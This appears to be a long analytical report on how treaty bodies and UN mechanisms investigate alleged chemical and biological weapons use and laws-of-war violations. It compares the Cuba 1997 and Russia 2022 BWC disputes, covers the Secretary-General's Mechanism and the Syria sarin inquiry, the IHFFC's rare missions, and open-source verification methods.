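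Russia circulated long dossiers that it said contained secret documents. It also cited Ukraine's destruction of dangerous pathogens in the first days of the war as evidence of a cover-up. The United States and Ukraine denied the allegations and said the projects protected public health. Zanders found that many of the documents had been public for years, some of them on the website of the US embassy in Kyiv. Scientists had published results from the projects, and the United States had listed the work in its reports to other members. Ukraine had destroyed the pathogens on the advice of the World Health Organization, which wanted to prevent an accidental release during the fighting.

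Russia's case was legally harder to prove than Cuba's because the convention does not mention research and permits work with dangerous germs for peaceful purposes. Article X encourages members to share equipment and knowledge for such purposes. Russia therefore had to show not only that the laboratories had germs and American money, but also that their work had a purpose the convention prohibits.

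The Security Council discussed Russia's claims on 11 March, 18 March and 13 May 2022. Each time, UN disarmament officials said that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. They also said that they had neither the mandate nor the technical means to investigate. Russia replied that the officials relied on reports written by the United States and Ukraine, which nobody could verify. That criticism was fair, but it applied to every member that files such reports, and Lentzos and Littlewood note that Ukraine publishes its reports while Russia does not.

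Russia had also turned down a chance to visit one of the laboratories it complained about. In 2018 Georgia invited foreign experts to the Lugar Centre in Tbilisi, an American-backed laboratory that Russia had accused for years of breaking the treaty. Russia dismissed the invitation because voluntary visits have no formal status under the convention. A visit arranged by the host could not have ruled out all concealment, but it would have let Russian specialists question the staff.

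### The September meeting

On 29 June 2022 Russia requested a formal consultative meeting under Article V, saying that the United States and Ukraine had not answered its questions. Lentzos and Littlewood point out that Russia had already gone to the Security Council, although governments generally treat Article V as the earlier step. Zanders found no formal exchange between Russia and the accused governments like the one Cuba had pursued in 1997, though the rules do not require one.

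Members opened the meeting on 26 August, 58 days after the request, and held the substantive discussions in September. György Molnár of Hungary chaired the meeting. The agenda allowed two days for the allegations and the responses to them, one day for other members to speak and another for the report. This gave the parties more time than Cuba and the United States had in 1997, but the meeting still had no staff who could visit a laboratory or check a document at its source.

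The meeting ended without consensus on an outcome. According to a notice on the website of SSPC, an Indian research institute, no other state formally accused the United States or Ukraine of breaking the treaty. This was a poor result for Russia, although governments that declined to accuse the United States had not necessarily accepted the US defence. Lentzos and Littlewood had warned in July that many countries might stay silent to avoid a confrontation between the two powers.

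### The complaint under Article VI

Russia took its case back to the Security Council in October 2022, this time as a formal complaint under Article VI, which no member had used before. Russia's draft resolution called for a commission of the Council's fifteen members to investigate the claims and report by the end of November.

The Council voted on 2 November. Russia and China supported the draft resolution, while France, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed it. The ten elected members abstained. The resolution needed nine votes and received two, so it would have failed even if no state had a veto.

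Too few governments supported the investigation for it to begin, but the ten abstentions reveal little about what those governments thought of the evidence. Some may have rejected the accusation, and others may have disliked the proposed commission. It would have included both Russia, the accuser, and the United States, the accused, and would have had about four weeks to examine laboratories in a country at war.

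A better-designed inquiry would still have struggled to gain access. Zanders thought none of the three governments was likely to accept visits by outside experts. UN experts would have needed Ukraine's permission to enter even a laboratory in territory Russia had occupied, and he did not expect Ukraine to give it. The Secretary-General's authority to investigate did not help either, because it covers the alleged use of weapons rather than research.

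### The two cases side by side

| | Cuba, 1997 | Russia, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Accused | United States | United States and Ukraine |
| Alleged breach | Release of crop-eating insects from a plane on one day | Weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories over many years |
| Main evidence | A pilot's sighting, and the time and place of the infestation | Documents about the laboratories and their American funding |
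| Before the request | Diplomatic notes, the UN Secretary-General and the Disarmament Commission | Three Security Council discussions |
| Request to opening of formal meeting | 56 days | 58 days |
| Declared support from others | North Korea, in writing | No other state made a formal accusation; China voted for an investigation |
| Follow-up by the consultative meeting | Written observations and a chair's report | None agreed |
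| Security Council complaint | None | Resolution failed, with two votes in favour |
| On-site investigation | None | None |
| Finding on the accusation | None | None |

Cuba's accusation would have been easier to test than Russia's. Cuba had named an aircraft, a date and a farm, and a small scientific team could have learned a good deal about all three. Russia's claims covered several laboratories and changed over time. Investigators would have needed staff interviews, laboratory records and evidence of what the work was for, and some uncertainty would probably have remained.

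### Successful consultation or failed fact-finding?

UNIDIR calls the 1997 process a procedural success. Cuba and the United States both presented their arguments, other members could comment, and the chair reported on time. Lentzos and Littlewood found the experience underwhelming but agree that it worked as intended, because it brought a compliance concern before the other members. Zanders adds that it helped manage the conflict, since the two countries more or less agreed to disagree.

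That success depended on Cuba's willingness to drop the matter. Cuba had asked for an investigation and did not get one, but it made no further complaint about the insects. Russia went back to the Security Council within weeks of its own meeting. The procedure calmed Cuba's dispute but left Russia's unresolved, mainly because the two countries wanted different things from it.

The procedure failed to establish the facts both times. In 1997 Soutar concluded that members needed an effective protocol, the verification agreement they were then negotiating. Without one, true and false accusations can both end in an exchange of documents and no finding. This is unfair to victims, who cannot prove an attack, and to innocent governments, which cannot clear their names. Donald Mahley, the head of the American delegation, told Voice of America that year that "there was not any exoneration to be done".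 He may have been right about the insects, but the chair's report had not exonerated his government.

The procedures' failure to establish the facts matters more than their success in arranging a meeting. Governments can argue about evidence without a treaty, and Cuba and Russia had both already done so at the UN. The consultative meeting gave them a set date and a formal audience. It could also have provided independent scientific advice if a government had requested specialised assistance, but in 1997 neither Cuba nor the United States did.

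### The working group before 2027

Members set up a working group at the Ninth Review Conference in late 2022 to propose ways of strengthening the convention. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* lists seven subjects in the group's mandate, including compliance and verification. The group also has to design one mechanism to assess developments in science and technology and another to support international cooperation.

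The mandate avoids a dispute about verification that is more than twenty years old. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) repeats the conference's statement that the new group does not replace or change the mandate of the Ad Hoc Group, which negotiated the failed verification protocol. Governments that want to resume those negotiations can therefore join the new discussions without giving up their position, but the group has to work around the dispute.

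Compliance and verification has also had to share the group's time with the other subjects. UNODA's timetable for the fifth session, in December 2024, placed it alongside the two proposed mechanisms. CBW Events, which publishes daily reports on the talks, records a suggestion that the mechanisms be added as separate topics to the original seven.

By 1 October 2025 the group had a draft final report, with compliance and verification measures still among its subjects. A draft is some progress, but it gives members no new power to inspect laboratories. UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023) describes the existing system as a mix of legally binding, politically binding and voluntary measures, with verification as a missing fourth layer. That layer was still missing in 2026, though UNIDIR (2026) reported on tools that could inform future work on a verification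 mechanism, including software that detects when a bacterial strain differs from the one expected.

Members could improve Article V without first agreeing on a full inspection system. In 2022 UNIDIR suggested that they arrange funding for consultative meetings in advance, give the convention's small support staff a role in bilateral consultations, and write procedures for calling in specialised assistance. The last change would have helped most in Cuba's case, where a few independent scientists could have examined the insects and the plane. Members could next adopt such procedures at the Tenth Review Conference, due by 2027.

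## What can the UN Secretary-General investigate, and who can stop it?

A government can ask the UN Secretary-General to send outside scientists to examine a suspected biological attack. The mandate is General Assembly resolution 42/37 C of 30 November 1987, reproduced in the United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (1989). The Secretary-General is to investigate reports of chemical, biological or toxin weapons use that may violate the Geneva Protocol of 1925 or customary international law, "in order to ascertain the facts of the matter", and must tell all member states the result. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, and the Security Council recognised the mechanism in resolution 620 of 1988.

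The mandate covers only the use of weapons, so it does not extend to a secret stockpile or a suspicious research programme. Russia's claims about Ukrainian laboratories fell outside it for this reason.

Any UN member can report an alleged use, whether or not it was the victim. *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons* (Jakob, Kloth and Mergler, 2024) describes several reasons for doing so. A state that believes it was attacked may want outside confirmation, and an accused state may want to clear its name. In a civil war, a third country may report a government that would not report itself.

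The Secretary-General alone decides whether to investigate. Neither the General Assembly nor the Security Council votes on the decision, so no permanent member can veto it. Secretaries-General have still consulted Council members before launching missions, and some governments have pressed them not to investigate.

### Why a team needs permission to enter

Six experts from Bulgaria, Egypt, France, the Soviet Union, Sweden and the United States wrote the guidelines for investigations in 1988 and 1989. They argued most about how to get a team to the site in time. They agreed that any state should admit investigators if asked, but accepted that each government would decide for itself, so they wrote every provision as a recommendation. On access, they wrote only that states "should be called upon not to refuse" a request.

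The General Assembly endorsed the guidelines in 1990, but its resolutions do not bind member states. Only the Security Council could order a government to admit the team, and any of its five permanent members could veto that order.

If a team cannot enter safely, the Secretary-General should find out whether evidence is available in a neighbouring country, where investigators might examine refugees or samples carried across the border. If that is also impossible, the Secretary-General can assess the accuser's information and any samples it has sent, but must acknowledge that nobody could verify them. The Secretary-General should also watch for a later chance to visit. A government can therefore keep investigators away from the site by refusing entry, but the Secretary-General can still issue a report.

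### From the first report to the findings

UNODA's *Updated Appendices to the UNSGM Guidelines & Procedures* (2007) set out what a state should include when it reports an attack. The state should explain what raised its suspicion, such as an outbreak of a disease not normally found in the area, and give a timeline. It may also name a suspected perpetrator.

When a state reports an attack, the Secretary-General judges whether the information is sufficient and credible, with help from expert consultants, senior specialists on the UN's roster. If the report is unclear, the state should clarify it within 24 to 36 hours. The target under the guidelines is to decide within 24 hours of the report whether to send a team, and for the team to leave within another 48 hours. The Secretary-General may decline to send one if doubts remain or if too much time has passed for a team to establish the facts,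 but must explain the decision to the reporting state.

The Secretary-General picks the team from qualified experts on the roster and alerts laboratories that might have to analyse samples. The host state may attach an observer to the team and receive duplicates of the team's samples, provided this does not obstruct the work. The team should be free to interview anyone it considers necessary.

Investigators give most weight to samples they collected themselves and kept in their custody throughout. Where possible, they prepare three sets of samples. Each set includes clean control samples that the laboratory cannot tell apart from the suspect ones, so that false positives can be detected. Two laboratories analyse their sets immediately. A third laboratory analyses its set only if the first two disagree or reach no clear result, or if other circumstances require it.

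The team also examines patients, reads their medical records and, where appropriate, attends or conducts post-mortems. Any expert who disagrees with the others may put a personal view in the final report. The experts must include anything they learn about a weapon's origin. Jakob and colleagues conclude that the general mandate at least implicitly allows a mission to identify those responsible, but whether a particular team may do so depends on its instructions.

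### "Yellow rain" and the war between Iran and Iraq

The mechanism grew out of an inquiry that failed for lack of access. The United States accused Laotian and Vietnamese forces of using chemical and toxin weapons against the Hmong, an ethnic minority in Laos, in incidents that became known as "yellow rain". It also accused Vietnam of chemical attacks in Cambodia, and the Soviet Union of similar attacks in Afghanistan. In 1980 the General Assembly voted 78 to 17, with 36 abstentions, to request an investigation over the Soviet bloc's opposition.

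None of the accused governments cooperated, so the experts could not visit any of the sites. In 1982 they reported signs that someone might have used a toxic chemical in some instances, but they could not reach a firm conclusion. Independent scientists later concluded from published evidence that yellow rain probably had a natural cause. By refusing to cooperate, the accused governments left in place an accusation that an on-site investigation might have disproved.

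Investigators had better access in the Iran–Iraq war because Iran wanted them there. The United Nations' *Report of the Mission Dispatched by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1986) records that the Secretary-General first appointed specialists in March 1984, at Iran's request and after consulting Iraq. According to Jakob and colleagues, the missions continued until 1988 and confirmed repeated chemical attacks on Iran.

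Both superpowers initially opposed these investigations. The Soviet Union thought they encroached on the Security Council's powers, while the United States hoped Iraq would win and was willing to overlook its chemical attacks. Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar sent the missions anyway. Their findings did not stop the attacks but made them much harder to deny. Western governments and the Council later named Iraq as the perpetrator, and Iraq admitted using chemical weapons against Kurds in the Iraqi village of Halabja.

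The two investigations of 1992 were smaller. Mozambique's government accused the rebel movement RENAMO of a chemical attack, and the experts could neither confirm nor rule it out. Azerbaijan accused Armenia of using chemical weapons, Armenia itself requested an investigation, and the team found no evidence that it had used them. Nobody activated the mechanism again for two decades.

### Five months of waiting over Khan al-Assal

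On 19 March 2013 a rocket landed in Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo, about 300 metres from a Syrian army position. Syria's government told the UN that rebels had fired it and that the smoke had killed 25 people and injured more than 110. It requested an investigation the next day. On 21 March the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, established a mission, and he later put the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström in charge. The UN ran the investigation because Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the OPCW and the World Health Organization (WHO) supplied specialists.

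Also on 21 March, France and Britain asked Ban to investigate Khan al-Assal and two other places, Otaybah and Homs. Syria, which had asked about one incident, now faced an inquiry into several, including attacks that other governments blamed on its army. The United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013) reports that between March and May, the UN repeatedly told Syria that the Secretary-General had to consider every credible allegation, whichever state had made it.

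Sellström's advance team flew to Cyprus on 7 April to be ready for an early agreement and waited there until 12 May. Meanwhile, the mission gathered information from other governments. In June the United States reported its own conclusion that Syrian government forces had used sarin at Khan al-Assal. The inspectors reached Damascus on 18 August, 151 days after Syria's request. Even a government that has requested an investigation can delay it for months by bargaining over its scope.

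### Seven and a half hours in Ghouta

The team was in Damascus preparing to visit Khan al-Assal and two other sites when rockets hit the Ghouta suburbs early on 21 August. Several governments asked Ban to send the inspectors there at once, and he told the team to make Ghouta its priority. The UN secured a ceasefire of five hours a day from 26 to 29 August through an understanding with the Syrian government and separate arrangements with other parties to the conflict.

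On 26 August a sniper shot at the convoy, but the inspectors still spent two hours in Moadamiyah, in western Ghouta. On 28 and 29 August they spent a total of five and a half hours in Zamalka and Ein Tarma, in eastern Ghouta. United Nations (2013) describes what they collected.

| Evidence | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rockets | Several surface-to-surface rockets, measured, photographed and sampled | Sarin in samples from most of the rockets or fragments |
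| Samples from the surroundings | 30 | Sarin, its breakdown products or by-products of its manufacture in most of them |
| Medical examinations | 36 survivors, selected from 80 | 78 per cent had lost consciousness and 61 per cent had been short of breath |
| Blood, urine and hair | 34 of the 36 survivors | Blood and urine showed that almost all had been exposed to sarin |
| Interviews | More than 50 | Accounts consistent with the medical and laboratory results |

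The doctors selected people with severe symptoms, so the percentages do not show how badly the attack affected Ghouta as a whole. The team reached the first site five days after the attack, which might have given somebody time to plant a rocket or contaminate soil. Faking sarin exposure in the blood and urine of more than 30 people would have been far harder, and these results make the finding very strong. An inspector kept the samples in sight or under seal until OPCW laboratory staff received them at Rotterdam airport on 31 August, while Syrian representatives watched.

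The report came out on 16 September, less than four weeks after the attack. It found "clear and convincing evidence" that rockets had delivered sarin, but it did not identify who had fired them, because the mission's terms of reference limited it to establishing facts. Ban called the attack a war crime but also did not say who was responsible.

Governments drew their own conclusions from the report. According to The Moscow Times (2013), the United States, Britain and France said it proved the Syrian government's guilt. Russia called the findings preconceived and politically tainted, and blamed the rebels.

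The mission's final report, in December, makes the charge of bias hard to sustain. Governments had reported 16 allegations, and the mission dropped nine, all made by France, Britain, Qatar and the United States, because the information was insufficient or not credible. It concluded that chemical weapons had been used in five places: Ghouta, Khan al-Assal, Saraqueb, Jobar and Ashrafiah Sahnaya. The inspectors' own letter names all five, although Jakob and colleagues count four confirmed cases. In three of the five, Syria's government had made the complaint and reported its own soldiers among the victims.

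The restriction on assigning blame probably made it easier for Syria to admit the team, but it also meant that Syria and the United States could each cite the finding on Khan al-Assal and accuse the other side of the attack. Later investigators in Syria could name perpetrators only because they had a separate mandate to do so.

### Why a biological attack would be harder

For the inspectors in Ghouta, sarin in a person's blood meant exposure to a manufactured nerve agent. A bacterium in a patient's blood is much more ambiguous, because most potential biological weapons agents also occur in nature. Investigators would have to determine whether the infection came from an attack, a laboratory accident or an ordinary outbreak.

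Investigators can look for a disease in the wrong place or season, an unusual pattern of ages among patients, or a strain that resists the usual drugs. Each of these could have an innocent explanation. Even signs of genetic engineering would not prove an attack, since the organism might have escaped from a laboratory doing legitimate research. A team might well identify the exact organism that made people ill and still be unable to say whether anybody released it on purpose.

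Such an inquiry would also be harder to organise. The Syria mission used the OPCW's trained inspectors, written procedures and tested laboratories, and no comparable body exists for biological weapons. The WHO could help with the medical work, but its 2024 guidance on tracing the origins of outbreaks excludes deliberate releases. WHO staff, national health officials and the police might all investigate the same outbreak and compete for access to the same patients and samples.

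The quality of the laboratories varies too, since a laboratory needs only a government's nomination to join the roster. The 1989 guidelines recommend trials in which laboratories analyse the same prepared samples, but only the Secretary-General receives the overall results. Germany's Robert Koch Institute now runs such trials for viruses, bacteria and toxins. Laboratories also have to explain their methods to hostile governments, and some of their scientists have warned that new automated tests may be unsuitable because outsiders cannot see how the machine produced its result.

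The Secretary-General has never used the mechanism to investigate a suspected germ attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, has proposed a separate team to investigate serious outbreaks of unknown origin. The team could start work on weaker evidence than the Secretary-General needs, so governments would not have to allege an attack before anyone knew whether one had occurred. The proposal still has no agreed funding or legal basis.

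### Russia's attempt to involve the Security Council

In 2020 Russia submitted a draft resolution to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee. It called for a review of the guidelines and would have required states to raise biological allegations only through the Biological Weapons Convention. States would have had to complain under Article VI to the Security Council, where the veto applies. The Soviet Union had similarly defended the Council's prerogatives during the Iran–Iraq war.

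Russia argued that nobody had revised the guidelines since the 1980s, although science had changed a great deal. Its opponents replied that only the Secretary-General could start a revision, and that the guidelines had worked in Syria and in exercises. Several Western governments said that Russia wanted to destroy the mechanism's independence. Iran voted for the draft as a whole but against the paragraph on the Council, because it wanted investigations to stay independent of the Council, which it thought Western states dominated.

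| Year | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 31 | 67 | 63 |
| 2021 | 31 | 64 | 77 |
| 2022 | 30 | 65 | 77 |

Russia left the Council out of its drafts in 2021 and 2022, but it raised the matter with members of the Biological Weapons Convention, proposing that government experts write rules for investigations under Article VI. In 2023 and 2024, it repeated its call to revise the Secretary-General's guidelines on behalf of itself and 13 other states.

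Russia's complaint that the guidelines are old is only partly fair. The main text dates from 1989, but experts updated the technical appendices in 2007 to deal with biological cases. A review of the guidelines need not involve the Security Council, whereas Russia's 2020 proposal would have let any permanent member shield itself or an ally from investigation. Russia has lost every vote, but the abstentions suggest that many governments are not committed to defending the mechanism. Some non-aligned states have long played down its role in the biological treaty, probably because they fear it will become a substitute for the binding verification agreement they want.

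### How ready is it now?

The July 2026 issue of UNODA's newsletter *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* lists 649 qualified experts, who would do the fieldwork, along with 139 expert consultants and 102 laboratories. In December 2025 the roster had 660 experts, 131 consultants and 97 laboratories.

The roster is also geographically lopsided. In November 2024, 47 of the 92 listed laboratories were in the UN's group of Western European and other states, and only one was in Latin America or the Caribbean. An accused government could use this imbalance to dispute a result, however good the science. UNODA paid for four laboratories to attend a workshop in Berlin in May 2026 to help widen participation.

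Few experts receive training in any one year. The July newsletter lists three courses: a basic course in Johannesburg for 16 people, an online course on shipping dangerous samples for 15, and a field safety course in Thailand for 11. That is at most 42 people, or about 6 per cent of the qualified experts. UNODA also checks once a year whether people on the roster answer when it calls, but shares the results only with the governments that nominated them.

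Voluntary contributions fund this work, and Canada and Britain are among the regular donors. In the newsletter's January issue, UNODA warned that funding for 2026 had become less predictable and that it might have to cut activities. It would be unwise to rely on a few donors for the only international means of investigating a biological attack, especially since a team needs practice working together.

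Germany tested the whole process in a simulated biological investigation in 2022. The exercise showed that the mechanism could work but that the roster needed more people skilled in interviewing, communication and media analysis. UNODA scheduled a course on investigative interviewing in Nairobi for October 2026 and a pilot simulation exercise in Brindisi, Italy, from 30 November to 4 December.

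## Why has the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission been used so rarely?

Unlike the Secretary-General's experts, the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission (IHFFC) is not limited to investigating particular weapons. It has existed since 1991 but has carried out only two missions, one in eastern Ukraine in 2017 and one concerning Gaza in 2024. Neither mission followed the inquiry procedure that governments wrote for the Commission.

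### What Article 90 allows

The commission's legal basis is Article 90 of the First Additional Protocol, the 1977 treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions' protection of war victims. States that join the protocol must make a separate declaration to accept the commission's authority, and the commission could not be set up until twenty had done so. In a statement to the UN in autumn 2025, the commission said that 78 of the protocol's 175 members had accepted its authority, most recently Andorra and Honduras. These states elect the commission's 15 independent experts every five years, and Switzerland was due to organise the next election in the last quarter of 2026.

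If both states have made the declaration, either can accuse the other of a serious violation, and the commission can open an inquiry without the accused state's consent. Braverman (2026), in *Fact-Finding in International Law*, reads the article as also letting a state outside the conflict request an inquiry if it has made the declaration. In other situations, a party to the conflict generally has to request the inquiry and the other side has to consent.

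These conditions were a compromise. At the conference that drafted the protocol between 1974 and 1977, some governments wanted compulsory inquiries, while others considered them an intolerable intrusion on their sovereignty. According to Braverman, many commission members have said that the drafters made the conditions strict so that the commission would never operate.

For each inquiry, the commission forms a seven-person chamber made up of five of its own members and one person appointed by each side. The commission reports to the parties to the conflict and may publish its findings only if they all ask it to. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* explains that the process is meant to defuse accusations between enemies rather than to hold people to account, as a court does.

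Article 90 also tasks the commission with using its good offices to help bring warring parties back to respecting the Geneva Conventions and the protocol. In diplomacy, "good offices" means an outsider's help in settling a dispute, such as carrying messages between the sides. The commission has stretched the term to cover fact-finding.

### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. MSF called for an inquiry by the commission, which offered its services to the United States and Afghanistan. Neither government consented. The US military conducted its own investigation, concluded that the crew had mistaken the hospital for another building, and disciplined 16 people.

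Neither government had accepted the commission's authority, and the United States has never ratified Additional Protocol I. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) had no right to request an inquiry under Article 90 of the protocol because it is not a party to any conflict.

Another difficulty was that governments wrote Article 90 for wars between states, but American and Afghan government forces were fighting on the same side against the Taliban. The commission holds that it can also work in internal wars. Kalshoven wrote in *International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* that no government had objected to this position. But Charles Garraway, a former member, calls it controversial in the Lieber Institute's *The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission and Gaza* (2024) and says some states reject it. The American and Afghan governments could have avoided this dispute by agreeing to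 an investigation.

### The mine at Pryshyb

On 23 April 2017, an explosion hit a vehicle near the village of Pryshyb, in a part of Ukraine's Luhansk region that armed groups controlled. The vehicle belonged to a monitoring mission from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a regional body whose 57 members include Russia and Ukraine. The explosion killed a paramedic working for the mission and injured two monitors.

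The OSCE's Secretary General, Lamberto Zannier, asked the commission to lead a forensic investigation, and a memorandum of understanding set out the terms. Alfredo Labbé, a Chilean ambassador and the commission's vice-president, led the team. It interviewed witnesses, studied the injuries and examined the vehicle, the site and material collected there. The team's mandate did not cover criminal responsibility.

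The OSCE's members received the report on 7 September 2017, and a summary is public. Braverman recounts its main findings. The most likely cause was a Russian-made anti-tank mine laid only a day or two earlier. The patrol was probably not the target, because the monitors seldom used that track and had decided to take it at the last minute, which left an attacker little time to lay a mine. But it was well known that civilians often drove there, so laying an anti-vehicle mine on the road violated the laws of war whoever did it.

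This was a more useful answer than the public record offered. In a report covering three months of the war, UN human rights monitors wrote that a landmine had probably caused the same explosion, but they drew no legal conclusion about it. Braverman also credits the commission's inquiry with allowing the OSCE to keep operating in Ukraine and with making private talks about mines possible. She may be right, but she had access only to the summary of the inquiry's report and cites no record of such talks.

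### Why an agreement with the OSCE worked

The agreement avoided the usual obstacle because the commission was working for an organisation that had suffered a loss, rather than for one of the warring sides. The OSCE could provide its own staff as witnesses and its own vehicle as evidence without a government's permission. It also accused neither Russia nor Ukraine of anything, which probably made the inquiry easier for both to tolerate. The commission classed the mission as good offices and so did not apply Article 90's conditions for an inquiry. But the memorandum gave the team no power to enter Pryshyb, so the armed groups there presumably let it in.

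Ukraine could have accused Russia under the automatic procedure in 2017 because both states had declarations in force accepting the commission's authority. Braverman records that Ukraine made its declaration in 1990 and that Russia withdrew its own only in 2019. These dates contradict her argument that a formal inquiry would have needed Russia's consent because Russia did not recognise the commission's authority. On her reading of the procedure, any other accepting state could also have accused Russia. The OSCE could not have requested a formal inquiry because it was not a state.

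No state formally requested an inquiry into the fighting in eastern Ukraine. Russia denied that it was a party to the fighting, so a request would have begun with a dispute over whether this was a war between states. By the time Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, it had withdrawn its standing acceptance of the commission's inquiries, and the commission would have needed Moscow's consent to investigate.

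### Poland and the Gaza convoy

The commission used good offices again after Israeli missiles hit a World Central Kitchen aid convoy in Gaza on 1 April 2024 and killed seven people. Within a week it wrote to the governments of countries whose citizens had died, including Australia, Britain, Canada, Poland and the United States. Poland accepted on 11 April. According to the Polish government (2024), the commission was to establish the circumstances of the attack under a memorandum signed on 20 June. The Polish government's *Report of the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2025) records that Poland received a confidential report that October.

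Israel has not joined the protocol, and Garraway saw no indication that it had agreed to the commission's involvement. An Israeli military inquiry had already concluded that its forces mistook an aid worker for a gunman. The harder questions were how the forces came to approve the strike and why the drone operators had not been told of the convoy's planned movements, which the charity said it had coordinated with the army. Israel holds most of the records needed to answer these questions. Because the report is confidential, outsiders cannot tell how much the commission found out.

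The commission listed only these two missions in its 2025 statement to the UN, and no later one has come to light.

### Is this use of good offices lawful?

Braverman writes that the commission could defend its approach by distinguishing between its two functions. Article 90 attaches the rules on acceptance and consent to the power to "enquire", so they arguably do not apply when the commission uses its good offices to "facilitate" respect for the law. The UN General Assembly has put the two functions in separate paragraphs of its resolutions since 2004, and from 2018 it noted the Luhansk mission with approval.

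But the commission's own rules call for it to consider good offices after an inquiry, which suggests that good offices are meant to follow an inquiry rather than replace it. Françoise Krill, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), argued in 1991 that the commission could not restore respect for the law without assessing the facts. If she was right, good offices missions would need the same consent as inquiries. The drafting history supports the same conclusion, since governments that had insisted on consent are unlikely to have intended such an easy way around it.

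The commission's reading is therefore open to challenge, though Braverman thinks it unlikely that governments or an international court will overturn it. The legal weakness has done little harm so far because neither mission set out to establish a state's guilt. But a government facing a damaging report could cite that weakness to dismiss the findings without answering them.

### Consent, confidentiality or competition?

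The consent rule explains much of the commission's inactivity. Ninety-seven parties to the protocol have not accepted the commission's authority, and Israel and the United States are outside the protocol. Kunduz is the clearest example, because the commission was willing and the victims' organisation wanted an inquiry, but the US and Afghan governments could stop it by withholding consent. The Pryshyb investigation went ahead after the commission received a request that did not depend on the warring states.

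Garraway gives a related reason, that no war broke out between two accepting states while the commission was trying to find a role. Even an undeclared war would have counted, since the protocol covers any armed conflict between states. From 2014 to 2019, the conflict in Ukraine was an important exception if Russia was a party to it, as many governments and UN bodies accepted. The automatic right was available then and no government used it, so the lack of eligible wars cannot be the whole explanation.

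Confidentiality may also partly explain why the commission is so rarely used. Garraway notes that public denunciation has become a weapon of war, and an accuser gains little from a report it cannot publish. This is consistent with Ukraine's failure to request an inquiry, although Ukraine may have had other reasons. It doesn't explain Kunduz well, because MSF wanted the commission despite its secrecy, while the governments that secrecy would have protected turned it down. The OSCE could decide what to publish from the Luhansk report, so an agreement with an outside organisation can make the findings less secret than a formal inquiry would.

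Accusers also have alternatives that report in public. The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, can create a commission of inquiry by majority vote without the consent of the country concerned. Braverman counts 79 inquiries authorised by UN bodies since 1963, 36 of them by the Council. Only five of the 79 had the express consent of the state under investigation. The OSCE can also send experts under its Moscow Mechanism.

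The United States had been able to keep the IHFFC out of Kunduz, but it had no veto over the UN inquiry that followed the American and Israeli attacks on Iran in 2026. Missiles struck a primary school on the first day of the attacks, killing 168 children by the Iranian authorities' count. By 17 March the Council's fact-finding mission on Iran had started investigating the strike, according to Reuters (2026), while American military investigators thought their own forces were probably responsible. In September the mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in the conflict, and it also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026).

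These inquiries can begin without consent, but investigators need permission to enter. The UN's human rights monitors could not get into Crimea, so they followed events there from mainland Ukraine. Accused governments also reject the findings. Goswami's *‘Genocidal intent’* reports that Israel called a June 2026 report by the Council's commission on the Palestinian territories a "libellous sham". The commission later accused Israel of extermination in the West Bank, according to AFP's *UN probe accuses Israel of 'extermination' in West Bank* (2026).

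Braverman thinks specialists in the laws of war, working in confidence, would get more information from armies and be accused of bias less often. This is plausible, since an army might show a targeting file to investigators who cannot publish it. But neither of the commission's missions has publicly tested the idea, and in Kunduz the United States did not cooperate despite the promise of confidentiality.

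Competition from the Human Rights Council cannot explain the IHFFC's early inactivity, because the Council was created in 2006, when the commission had already been idle for 15 years. In the 1990s the commission did face growing demand for public accountability, which led to international criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda. Competing bodies have probably made governments less likely to turn to the commission, but the Kunduz and Luhansk cases both suggest that the consent rule is the more immediate obstacle.

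An agreement like the OSCE's removes only part of that obstacle. In 2015 the commission might have signed one with MSF and examined the hospital and its staff's records, but it would still have needed American help to learn what the gunship's crew had seen and what orders they had received. The commission has now offered to investigate attacks on UN peacekeepers. Like the OSCE, the UN would have its own witnesses and often its own access to the site. The ICRC's *Fact-finding in the age of distrust* (2026) argues that the commission could play a vital role in restoring respect for the law, although the ICRC is one of its main promoters. Most victims of war have no international organisation or foreign government to request an investigation, so in their cases the commission still depends on the consent of the states that are fighting.

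## What can open-source and civil-society evidence add to a compliance dispute?

Journalists and human rights groups can start an investigation without any government's consent, and they can often examine an attack without entering the country. They rely heavily on open-source evidence, material that anyone can see, request or buy, such as videos posted online, commercial satellite images, and trade and flight records. Leaked files are a borderline case, because the public can examine them only once someone publishes them. In Sudan, journalists and former inspectors have produced almost all the public evidence that the army used chlorine as a weapon, but no international inspection had followed by late November 2026.

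### How investigators check a video

Investigators usually begin with geolocation, working out where the camera was. They match fixed features in the footage, such as chimneys, storage tanks and road junctions, with satellite images. If several features line up from only one spot, investigators can be fairly confident of the location.

Dating the footage is harder. The event can't have happened after the footage was first uploaded, and a search for older copies can reveal that the footage came from another war. Once investigators know the location, they can estimate the time of day from the shadows. Satellite images from before and after the event may narrow down when a crater appeared.

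Investigators then look for corroboration from people who filmed or saw the event independently. Fifty accounts that repost one clip count as a single source. A second video from another angle, or testimony from a witness who has not seen the first video, is much stronger evidence.

Investigators preserve online evidence early because social media companies delete violent footage and often strip the time and location data from files. They save each file with its web address and the time of collection, then compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the copy since the investigator saved it, but not that the original was genuine.

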